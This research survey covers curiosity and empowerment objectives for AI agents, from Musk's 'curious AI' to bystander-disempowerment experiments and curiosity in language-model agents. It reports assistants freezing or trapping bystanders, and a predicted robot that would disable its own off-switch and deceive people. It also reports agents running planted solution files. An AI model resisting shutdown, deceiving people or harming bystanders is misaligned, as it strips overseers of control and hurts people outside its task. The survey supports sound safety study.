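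The scientific method offers some protection for freedom, because an AI that wants to know how humanity develops on its own must not interfere with what it observes. For the same reason, it would let people suffer through an epidemic or a war rather than stop it. Musk's hope of an age of plenty requires an AI that helps people.

Individuals would have even less protection than humanity as a whole. In the earlier coin example, the nth toss added about 1/(2n) nats of information. If people were as alike as tosses of one coin, the eight-billionth person would add about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. Real people differ in far more ways, so each would add more. Still, the AI would value each person for what it could not learn from the others, and a varied sample of people might be enough.

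### Curiosity and the value of information

Musk's plan treats knowledge as valuable in itself. An agent can also seek knowledge purely because it helps with something else. The value of information is the amount by which an observation improves the agent's expected result:

value of information = E[value of the best choice after observing] − value of the best choice now

Suppose a robot can deliver its box by a long route, worth 0.8, or by a shortcut that is open half the time. The shortcut is worth 1 if it is open and 0.5 if the robot has to turn back, for an average of 0.75. Without more information, the robot takes the long route. If it could first find out whether the shortcut was open, it would take the shortcut when open and the long route otherwise, for an average of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, so the information is worth 0.1.

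An ordinary reward for information gain gives a robot 1 bit for learning the state of the shortcut and 1 bit for reading a sealed letter that says either yes or no. Reading the letter doesn't help with the delivery, so a robot that calculates the value of information would leave it closed. The same robot would wake a resident to ask about the shortcut if the delay reduced its reward by less than 0.1. Calculating the value of information prevents only the intrusions that don't help with the task, unless the designers have included the resident's sleep in the objective. The robot would then weigh sleep in the same calculation, with no separate bonus for information to outweigh it.

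Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that a superintelligent AI would probably not need humanlike curiosity. Human curiosity is one way of getting useful information, and evolution shaped it long before science existed. A different mind could notice that odd discoveries are sometimes useful and set aside time to investigate anomalies, without enjoying it. It would avoid distractions such as useless puzzle games.

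An example from Cohen and colleagues supports part of this claim. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can choose a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the risky action will never give a reward. Trying it once at the start and continuing if it works is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the safe action. The agent therefore explores without any curiosity bonus. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the risky action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

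The agent may stop exploring too soon, because the risky action might have started to yield reward at step 101. How much such an agent explores depends on its prior beliefs. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter observes that almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior, and that a trade-off between learning and staying safe remains. Calculating how much to explore is also intractable in complicated worlds. Agents that played Montezuma's Revenge without a bonus rarely found any reward from which they could have learned the value of exploring.

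In principle, a capable mind could therefore do without curiosity as a final value, but developers may still produce minds that have it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that training might turn useful strategies into final values, as evolution did in humans. They also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own example of an AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to start valuing happiness because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted only knowledge would refuse to stop wanting it.

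Their argument therefore shows that Musk cannot count on curiosity to appear just because an AI is intelligent, but not that his AI would lose its curiosity. An AI built for some other purpose would study people only as far as that helped, and would have no reason to preserve them once it had learned enough.

### Understanding without a drive to act

Musk and his critics mostly discuss AIs that act to gain knowledge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) instead propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

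The design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty, so the system should weigh several plausible theories instead of relying on one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to help human researchers and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the risk of harm is too high.

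Suppose a delivery robot plans to ring a doorbell, and the system considers three theories about the resident. The first has a 70% probability and implies no risk of serious distress. The second has a 25% probability and implies a 10% risk. The third has a 5% probability and implies a 90% risk, perhaps because the resident is ill. The overall risk is (0.25 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.90) = 0.07, or 7%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the robot, whereas a system that used only the most likely theory would let it ring.

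A Scientist AI that worked as intended would have no incentive to act in order to obtain new data, because it would not be rewarded for doing so. This addresses the main weakness of Musk's plan, which is that people's safety depends on the AI finding them interesting. Such an AI would also have no incentive to keep itself switched on.

However, the separation is easy to undo. If someone repeatedly asks the system which action would best achieve a goal and connects its answers to a robot, the combination is an agent. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm and, like the cost signals described earlier, will miss whatever that definition leaves out. Developers would have to ensure that training did not produce hidden goals, the same problem Yudkowsky and Soares raise about a truth-seeking AI.

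The system also cannot learn everything from existing data. If nobody has ever rung a particular doorbell, the system can only report how uncertain it is about what would happen. Someone else then has to decide whether finding out justifies disturbing the resident's sleep.

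## Bystanders and objectives that count people's control

The intrinsic rewards described so far contain no term for people. Some researchers have added such a term by rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's control over their surroundings, rather than the assistant's own control. Researchers can use the same measure to calculate how much control other people lose in the process, and this work has led to the most direct experiments on neglect.

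### Neglect as a loss of control

Neglect is easier to measure if we define it as a loss of someone's control that has no effect on the agent's reward. In the earlier corridor example, a person in the next cell cut the robot's empowerment from 4 bits to zero. If a delivery robot leaves a crate beside a resident at the closed end, the resident loses the same 4 bits, but the robot's reward for the delivery doesn't change.

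In that example the robot interferes with the resident, but it could also neglect them by failing to help. Suppose the crate was already there, and a robot that could easily move it drives past. The resident has lost nothing compared with a world without the robot, but has lost 4 bits compared with a world where the robot clears every obstacle it meets. Any measurement of neglect therefore needs a reference, and the choice of reference determines whether failing to help counts.

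### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed avoiding the guess by rewarding the assistant for the person's empowerment:

r = r_general + c · (the person's empowerment)

Here r_general covers requirements that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight.

They first tested this in a grid where four blocks surrounded a simulated person and only the assistant could move the blocks. For comparison, another assistant tried to infer the person's goal from their movements. When one of its two candidate goals was correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was not among the candidates, the person succeeded in only 55% of trials. With the assistant that maximized empowerment, the person always succeeded but needed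 4.8 steps.

The goal-inferring assistant failed when it moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it left the block there.

Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot program that could override their controls. True empowerment took too long to compute, so the copilot's reward was based on how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random trajectories. The average success rate was 33% with this reward and 17% without it. But when the weight c was too high, the copilot prevented the person from landing by keeping the craft hovering, because a hovering craft can reach more positions than one on the ground.

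*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more complicated settings. It used effective empowerment, the version based on what the person actually does. The program learns to estimate how likely each future state is, both with and without knowing the person's current action. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first estimate to the second. If the person picks up an onion, making a finished soup twice as likely, and the soup gets finished, the assistant earns 1 bit.

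In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, this assistant and a simulated partner scored 91 points in a cramped kitchen. The score was 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 5 with one that used the method of Du and colleagues.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between a person's control and their success. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (b/e) · (the person's average reward)

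where b measures how reliably the person picks better actions and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The average is over all those goals, so someone with a particular goal could still do badly.

### Coding assistants that know when to stop

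Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a person types. Their method, Empower, creates training examples as follows:

1. Take an existing program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how likely the rest of the text is, one word fragment at a time.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to suggest that much and then stop.

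Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the next four fragments have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The first three together have a probability of 0.85, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.51, so the suggestion ends after the third. The reasoning is that text a programmer was almost certain to write carries little information about what the program will do, so an assistant that writes it saves them work and leaves the real choices to them.

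In a study with 18 programmers solving only competitive programming problems, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model limited to short suggestions. The assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, and people accepted 8.1% of them. The untrained model made 333 per person, and people accepted 6.2%. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would instead produce a power-seeking agent.

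These three methods reward the assistant for one person's control. The reward does not count the control of a colleague whose program depends on the same code.

### When helping one person costs another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The reference in their experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

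Their theorem concerns actions that increase the user's control and reduce the bystander's. If the trained assistant chooses such actions often enough for the losses to exceed any gains from the rest of its behaviour, the bystander loses control overall. Suppose it takes ten more such actions than the reference assistant, and each reduces the bystander's control by at least 0.3 bits. The losses total at least 3 bits, so if the offsetting gains are at most 2 bits, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off. The theorem mostly just adds up gains and losses, because it assumes a limit on the gains instead of deriving one. It is useful for directing attention to how often an assistant takes these actions, not just whether the room allows them.

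The experiments took place in 5×5 grids with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant. Boxes hemmed in the user at the start of every layout. The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither assistant's reward included the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

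| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. When an empowerment-maximizing assistant could move any box instead of just those beside it, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant had more ways to help the user and so was less likely to get in the bystander's way.

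The definition counts any drop in control, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance could lower their empowerment in about half the layouts. Rates between 43% and 61% are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, while 96% is strong evidence. The rates of 27% and 31% suggest that those assistants usually left the bystander with at least as much control as a random assistant would have.

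The measurement also covers only a few steps and doesn't account for what the assistant will do next. To estimate empowerment, the program tries each of the person's possible first moves and records where the person ends up after three steps. The person's later moves are random, as are all of everyone else's. The score therefore reflects only the position in which the assistant has left the bystander, so an assistant standing in a doorway gets the same score whether it is about to leave or intends to stay.

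### Why freezing paid under one objective

The assistants in the last row of the table could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. The goal-inferring assistant did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements were noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing the bystander removed this noise.

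The empowerment-maximizing assistant's reward was calculated as if the bystander would move at random. According to Yang and colleagues, this already allowed for the bystander's movements, so the assistant had less to gain by stopping them.

If this explanation is correct, a simplifying assumption in the calculation protected the bystander. An assistant that predicted how the bystander really moves might regain the incentive to freeze them, because someone who may step into the user's path reduces the user's control. Yang and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis, which would be easy to test by changing the assumption.

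Assistants that could not freeze anyone interfered in other ways. In one layout, an empowerment-maximizing assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved boxes towards the bystander's goal. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it.

### The bystander who stayed trapped

In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move any box on the grid, but it learned to leave this one in place. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so moving the box never helped the user reach it. The effect was more severe with the goal-inferring assistant. The other assistant had a slight reason to open the corner, because that gave the user more places to go.

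This is neglect by omission, and it counts as disempowerment only because the trained assistant is compared with a random one, which moves boxes about and sometimes frees the bystander by accident. Yang and colleagues describe the random assistant as a "no assistance" reference, but if the room had no assistant at all, the bystander would stay behind the box. Compared with that, the trained assistant would not count as having disempowered them.

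The assistants in this study tried to increase the user's control or progress, not their own, so the results apply to curious or empowerment-seeking agents only by analogy. In both cases, the agent's reward doesn't account for the bystander, so the agent has no reason to avoid blocking them or to free them. But an assistant has to get out of its user's way, whereas a robot that seeks its own control might take up space that both people need. A robot that seeks novelty might move the trapped bystander's box simply because the outcome would be new to it. An experiment could keep the same rooms and replace the assistant's reward with an intrinsic one, but nobody seems to have tried it.

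### Rewarding the assistant for both people's control

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less.

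The joint trial's rate of 96% (106 out of 110) comes from a separate set of rooms, so it should not replace the lower rates in the main table, where the same objective never disempowered the bystander in more than 56% of layouts. In the joint trial's rooms, a person had to pick up a key before entering a goal, and the researchers varied the positions of the keys and goals. Needing a key may give the assistant more ways to obstruct the bystander, which could explain the higher rate.

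Adding the two scores also allows the assistant to sacrifice one person for the other. Suppose it can leave the bystander trapped with 0 bits while the user has 5, or free the bystander so that each has 2. The sums are 5 and 4, so the assistant leaves the bystander trapped.

### An objective that protects the least powerful

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective that would lead the robot in this example to free the bystander. They reworked it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). The robot considers a wide range of goals that people might have and estimates how well each person could achieve them, without trying to learn anyone's actual goals.

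A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C²

where C is the probability that the person achieves a particular goal, discounted for delay, and the sum is over all the possible goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. Unlike ordinary empowerment, this measure uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and what they expect of others.

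The robot then combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, leaving the bystander trapped gives P = −log₂(1/32 + 1), or about −0.04. Freeing them gives P = −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. The robot therefore prefers to free them, although total power falls from 5 bits to 4.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each, no increase in one person's power can make up for reducing the other's to zero. But this protection weakens as the number of people grows. If three people have 1 bit each, taking away one person's last choice raises P if the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. The reworked paper proves that gains to k other people can't outweigh such a loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For a million other people, ξ would have to be about 20.

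Similar formulas combine power over time and across uncertain futures, so that the robot also avoids periods when people have little power and gambles that might leave them with little. The robot then maximizes the result softly, meaning it usually chooses better actions but sometimes chooses others. The probability of each action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits. With β = 5, an action that scores 1 bit higher is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximization because their measure may leave out something important about power, and a robot that fully maximized it could do serious damage.

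### How such a robot would behave

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives several predictions from simplified situations, including that the robot would limit how many options it offers a person. If the person picks the option they want 88% of the time when there are two, and makes more mistakes as the list gets longer, the robot would offer about six. A robot maximizing ordinary empowerment would make the list as long as possible.

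The robot would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of their goal by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, and asking twice lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once. It would also make binding promises, such as labelling its buttons and always doing what each label describes, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

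Some of the predictions are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it, unless they relied on it heavily or were likely to pause it often. In most cases it would disable a button that could destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. This would make it as hard to switch off as a robot that seeks its own empowerment, even though it would be preserving people's options rather than its own. The robot might also deceive people about each other's intentions if false expectations helped them coordinate, or gain power for itself through research that only it could understand.

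There is little experimental evidence. In the 2025 version, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. A test with one person cannot show whether the protection against inequality works.

### Whose control, and is it good for them?

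Designers still have to decide whose control counts. Myers and colleagues point out that changing a plus sign to a minus would turn their assistant into a tool for disempowering political opponents. Including everyone in the objective does not fully settle the question. Yang and colleagues note that nothing establishes how much weight the user and the bystander should each get, and Heitzig and Potham leave open who should count as human.

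More control is also not always better for the person who has it. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have far fewer holiday options after having a child. An assistant that maximized their options might discourage them from having children. The copilot that would not let people land failed in a similar way. A sleeping resident has almost no control over the next few minutes, so an assistant that considered only those minutes would have a reason to wake them by ringing the doorbell.

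Counting options can also give trivial choices more weight than important ones. If each wallpaper pattern is a separate goal, a choice among 1,024 patterns is worth 10 bits, while the choice of whether to see a doctor is worth 1. The designers can correct this by changing the list of goals, but then the robot's behaviour depends on their judgement of what people might want.

The measure also requires a model of each person. Myers and colleagues assume that the assistant can observe the person's actions, which may be difficult in practice. For the joint objective, the assistant must also know what every bystander can do, which is unlikely for a delivery robot on a busy street. If its model treats someone in a wheelchair as able to climb stairs, the robot will underestimate how much blocking the ramp restricts them. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which a convenient but inaccurate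 model makes people seem more powerful than they are. A robot with such a model could score well without helping anyone.

### Changes to what people believe

A person can also lose control because they no longer know how things are. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title phrase for changes to people's knowledge or beliefs that an agent's objective did not specify. A robot can leave someone with a false belief by moving their keys while they are out, or leave them ignorant by changing a password. It can also do harm by revealing something true, such as the plans for a surprise party.

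A measure that counts only the places a person can reach may miss all of these. Someone whose keys have been moved to a different drawer can still reach both drawers, but they will go to the wrong one first. A curious robot that rearranged the contents of cupboards to see what happened would leave people with many false beliefs about where things are.

Klassen and colleagues extended a standard remedy for side effects, which rewards the robot at the end of its task for how well a person will be able to do afterwards. Their version accounts for what the person has seen, so the robot expects them to act on outdated beliefs. They tested it in a simulated kitchen where the person could not see into closed cupboards or watch the robot. They compared it with an ordinary robot that pursued only its own task, and with one that considered the person's reward but assumed the person could see everything.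 The table shows how much reward the person lost.

| Situation | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that allows for limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
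| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three situations, the robot that allowed for limited knowledge put everything back where the person expected it. In the fourth, the other two robots knocked over the sign, and the person slipped. In the last, they left the cupboard open, and the person ate the food without knowing it had expired. These two cases show that a robot concerned with a person's welfare can still fail to protect them if it misjudges what they know.

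The good results depended on Klassen and colleagues weighting the person's reward about four times as heavily as the robot's own. Compared with what the ordinary robot did, putting the dishes and utensils back lowered the robot's reward by 4 points and raised the person's by 3.5 on average. With equal weights, the robot's loss would have outweighed the person's gain. The researchers also wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would have to learn them.

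The method penalizes a false belief only if it reduces the person's expected reward. Suppose a robot reads the private letters in a desk and puts them back exactly as they were. The owner can do everything they could do before, but now wrongly believes that nobody has read the letters. The method does not penalize the robot unless that belief leads the owner to do something that reduces their reward.

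## Curiosity in language-model agents

A large language model is a program that predicts text one fragment at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it run commands, browse websites or operate phone apps. Most of the curious agents described so far had an intrinsic reward, but language-model agents usually work without one. Researchers still use "curiosity" for several things these agents do, such as writing varied answers, following up on unexpected finds and choosing their own goals. Some of these behaviours are more likely to cause side effects than others. For example, an agent that investigates everything it finds may open someone's private files, whereas varying the answers to a maths problem disturbs nobody.

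### Five conditions

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, want to reserve the word for agents that learn about their surroundings on purpose. Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding agents for better predictions in 1991, is one of the co-authors. They set five conditions:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, not what it will write itself.
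2. **Update from interaction.** These predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes, not because of earlier training or a fixed library of documents.
3. **Act to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** The agent can still use what it learned once the original observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account.
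5. **Choose what to investigate.** The agent decides for itself which questions are worth asking.

An agent that meets the first four criteria is curious about a subject someone else chose. The fifth applies only to open-ended work, where nobody assigns the agent a subject.

Suppose an agent is studying a new material and has two equally likely hypotheses about it. Both predict that the material will melt at 500 degrees, but only one predicts that it will conduct electricity. The agent cannot distinguish between the hypotheses by heating the material, but it would gain 1 bit of information by testing the conductivity. An agent that generates ideas and tests them in arbitrary order is equally likely to start with either test. A curious agent would test the conductivity, revise its hypotheses and use the result to plan its next experiment.

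Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current agents "explore stochastically", like an agent that picks its tests arbitrarily. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so the same text always gives the same probabilities for what comes next. Developers can make the output more random, generate several answers or search through many lines of reasoning, but these methods only change how they sample from the model. Some agents also save notes on past failures or build a library of skills. In the examples that Amayuelas and colleagues examine, no component checks predictions about the environment or chooses actions to improve them.

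A few experimental systems come closer. WorldLLM writes hypotheses about how a simulated environment behaves, revises them after each round of observations, and uses an intrinsic reward to choose actions. Amayuelas and colleagues say it meets the first four conditions. AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting the fifth because it chooses its own research questions, but people still supply the data.

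An agent that met all five conditions could still be drawn to the noisy television. WorldLLM worked best when its reward was prediction error, which static can produce indefinitely, and did worse when its reward was based on learning progress. The conditions also don't cover effects on people. A robot could meet all five by ringing a doorbell at night to learn how often the sound wakes the resident.

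### Do agents already learn as they work?

One reply to this verdict is that language models do learn during a task, because their predictions improve as relevant text builds up in the context window. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the conditions on predicting and updating. They object that the agent doesn't choose its actions to improve those predictions, and loses the improvement when the text drops out of the window.

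This concession weakens the argument from fixed weights. A program that counts coin tosses has fixed code, yet its predictions improve as the count grows. The case against current agents therefore rests mainly on how they choose actions, which is hard to determine from outside a neural network. For systems that researchers cannot inspect internally, Amayuelas and colleagues say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is a weaker claim than their general verdict.

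They also reject two other replies. Agents that use tools interact with the world, but interaction alone does not show that their predictions improve. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but normally before deployment, so the agent cannot use it to learn from what it has just seen.

Some researchers have proposed behavioural tests that could help settle whether language-model agents are curious. For example, researchers could offer an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. If curiosity explains the preference, it should disappear when they switch off the intrinsic reward. To test retention, they could clear the context window but keep the agent's saved notes. The agent's predictions should stay accurate until they erase the notes too.

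### Bonuses for surprising answers

Language models can also receive an exploration bonus during training. In one common method, a model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The model may settle on one approach too early.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, first tried to count how often the model had used each line of reasoning. The count was of little use because most solutions fell into the same few categories. They then rewarded the model for writing solutions that it considered improbable:

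bonus = −(1/T) Σ log p

where T is the number of text fragments in the solution and p is the probability that the model gave each one. This is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · bonus)

where r is the reward for the final answer, ω is a weight that shrinks during training, α scales the bonus and κ caps it at a fraction of r.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 3. If the model gave every fragment a probability of 0.9, the bonus is about 0.1, so a correct answer earns 1.1 and a wrong one −0.9. At a probability of 0.5, the bonus would be 0.69, but the cap reduces it to 0.33, so a correct answer earns 1.33 and a wrong one −0.67. The model therefore gains most from unusual solutions that work and loses most from confident mistakes.

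Dai and colleagues tested this on a small model with 4 billion parameters. The bonus raised its average score on four sets of maths problems from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the two sets from AIME, a difficult school competition, the gain was about 2.5 points (rounded up to 3 in the paper's summary). When the weight ω stayed constant, the average remained at 48.2%. The best results came from keeping the weight high at first and then dropping it abruptly, which fits the earlier evidence that a lasting bonus can interfere with the task.

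A second bonus rewarded the model where several estimates of its expected score disagreed. Under a different training method, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with sixteen estimates.

Amayuelas and colleagues object that the perplexity bonus concerns the model's own text, not the world. A model can assign low probability to its own wording without learning anything about its surroundings. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, adds that a model could raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. The cap limits this problem because no wrong answer can earn more than a correct one, but a rambling solution with the right final answer could still earn more than a clear one.

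This objection is to the name more than to the method. The bonus improved the scores and kept the model's confidence linked to its accuracy, a link that disappeared during ordinary training. But we can learn little about side effects from these results, because a strange proof does no damage. If developers used the same bonus to train an agent that sends emails, it would reward unusual emails, whatever their effect on the recipients.

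### Rewards based on the surroundings

Other methods do respond to the environment. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises an agent for actions that bring no new informative observation, while the task reward keeps it working towards its goal. The researchers tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The penalty discourages useless repetition, but depending on what counts as informative, it could also discourage an agent from putting things back. In a real home, opening one more drawer would usually reveal something new, while closing it might not.

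*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses surprise to decide when an agent should look something up. Before the agent taps a button in a phone app, it predicts a description of the next screen. A curiosity score measures how far this prediction differs from the description the agent gives after seeing the screen, using a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the total score for an app passes a threshold, the system consults manuals, source code and records of earlier use, and summarises what it finds for the agent. These summaries raised the success rate on 116 phone tasks by an average of six percentage points.

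A news feed that changes each time the agent reads it could keep the score high, much like a noisy television, but the main drawback would be unnecessary reading. An agent that consults a manual instead of pressing unfamiliar buttons is also less likely to send a message or delete a photo by accident. Reading is not always harmless, however, because the records of earlier use could contain private information.

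### Solutions left in plain sight

Agents without a curiosity bonus might still investigate useful things they come across. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions in the agents' working environments. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, two sets of programming and computer tasks, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated emails, calendars and other everyday apps, they added a command to the help page with a note that it returned the complete solution to the task.

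gpt-oss-120b saw this note in 97.54% of its AppWorld runs but used the command in 0.53%. The gap was smaller elsewhere. The main models tested on Terminal-Bench found the solution in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. On SWE-Bench, they used the solution in 6% to 17% of runs.

A second language model read the agents' reasoning in runs where they had seen the solution but not used it. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, so suspicion does not explain why they left the solution unused. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in 78% of these runs. In most of the others, it mentioned the solution and moved on. In fewer than 1%, it said it preferred its own approach.

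Several changes made agents more likely to use what they found:

- **More reasoning.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. In AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.
- **Fewer tools.** On SWE-Bench, the same model used the solution in 17% of runs when it had only a command line, and in 11% when it also had a file editor. The editor did improve its success at the task.
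- **Direct instructions.** Telling it to investigate every file it found raised the rate on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. Telling it to find and run the solution file raised the rate to 95%.

Training also affected how often models used the planted solution. On AppWorld, a model trained on AppWorld tasks used it less often (3.7%) than one trained on a broader range of computer tasks (6.3%). Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn from examples in which every observation fits the plan, so they get little practice noticing observations that don't.

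They conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover, even under the best conditions. That claim is too strong for Terminal-Bench, where GLM-4.7 found the solution in 78.6% of runs and used it in 49.9%, so it used nearly two-thirds of the solutions it found. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The experiment shows that we can infer little from an agent leaving something alone. An agent that passes over a folder of private letters may not have registered them, rather than respected the owner's privacy. The instruction to investigate every file also raised success on the original Terminal-Bench tasks from 40% to 44.5%, so developers have a reason to use it. In a shared folder, the same instruction would lead the agent to read the letters.

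### Choosing what to learn

The planted solutions tested whether agents would investigate something relevant to an assigned task. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) instead let people and models choose their own goals. In an alchemy game, each player could try to brew any of six potions by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order. After some practice, players had 144 attempts at potions of their choice, with feedback after each. A surprise test then covered all six potions and two new ones whose recipes players could work out from the others.

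The researchers compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times. People gradually learned several recipes and then practised them in turn. They succeeded in 40% of their free attempts and scored 64% on the six familiar potions in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people in the free attempts but did worse in the test, because they had kept repeating easy potions they already knew how to make, which brings success but no learning progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than people in both parts.

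Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It chose easy potions and repeated its previous choice about as often as people did, and its test score on the familiar potions was nearly perfect. But it spread its choices among the six potions less evenly than people did. The entropy of its choices was below the human average of 1.67 nats. Choosing all six equally often would give ln 6, or 1.79 nats.

Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between practice and test for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but their choice of goals changed little. Telling models to act like the human participants also had little effect. Molinaro and colleagues also tested a later model, GPT-5.4, on the same on-screen version that people played, and report that their conclusions did not change. They acknowledge that the game is a controlled setting and that other models may behave differently.

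The alchemy game results are relevant to proposals to let language models decide what is worth learning, such as the interest filter described in the section on information gain. They show that designers cannot assume a model choosing its own goals will explore as people do. However, the filter used a model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, while the game measured what models chose for themselves. A model might predict human interests well without sharing them, so the results do not show that the filter fails.

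### Estimating control from transcripts

Researchers can use empowerment to study what agents can do without setting them a particular goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* introduces EELMA, a method that estimates effective empowerment from records of what an agent saw and did. EELMA measures the agents' control but does not reward them for it.

Text makes this difficult because many sentences can describe the same situation. EELMA first converts each observation into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then compares predictions of what the agent will see later, made with and without knowing the agent's action, just as the assistant of Myers and colleagues did for a person's actions. It learns to make these predictions by picking out what the agent actually saw later from among observations in other records.

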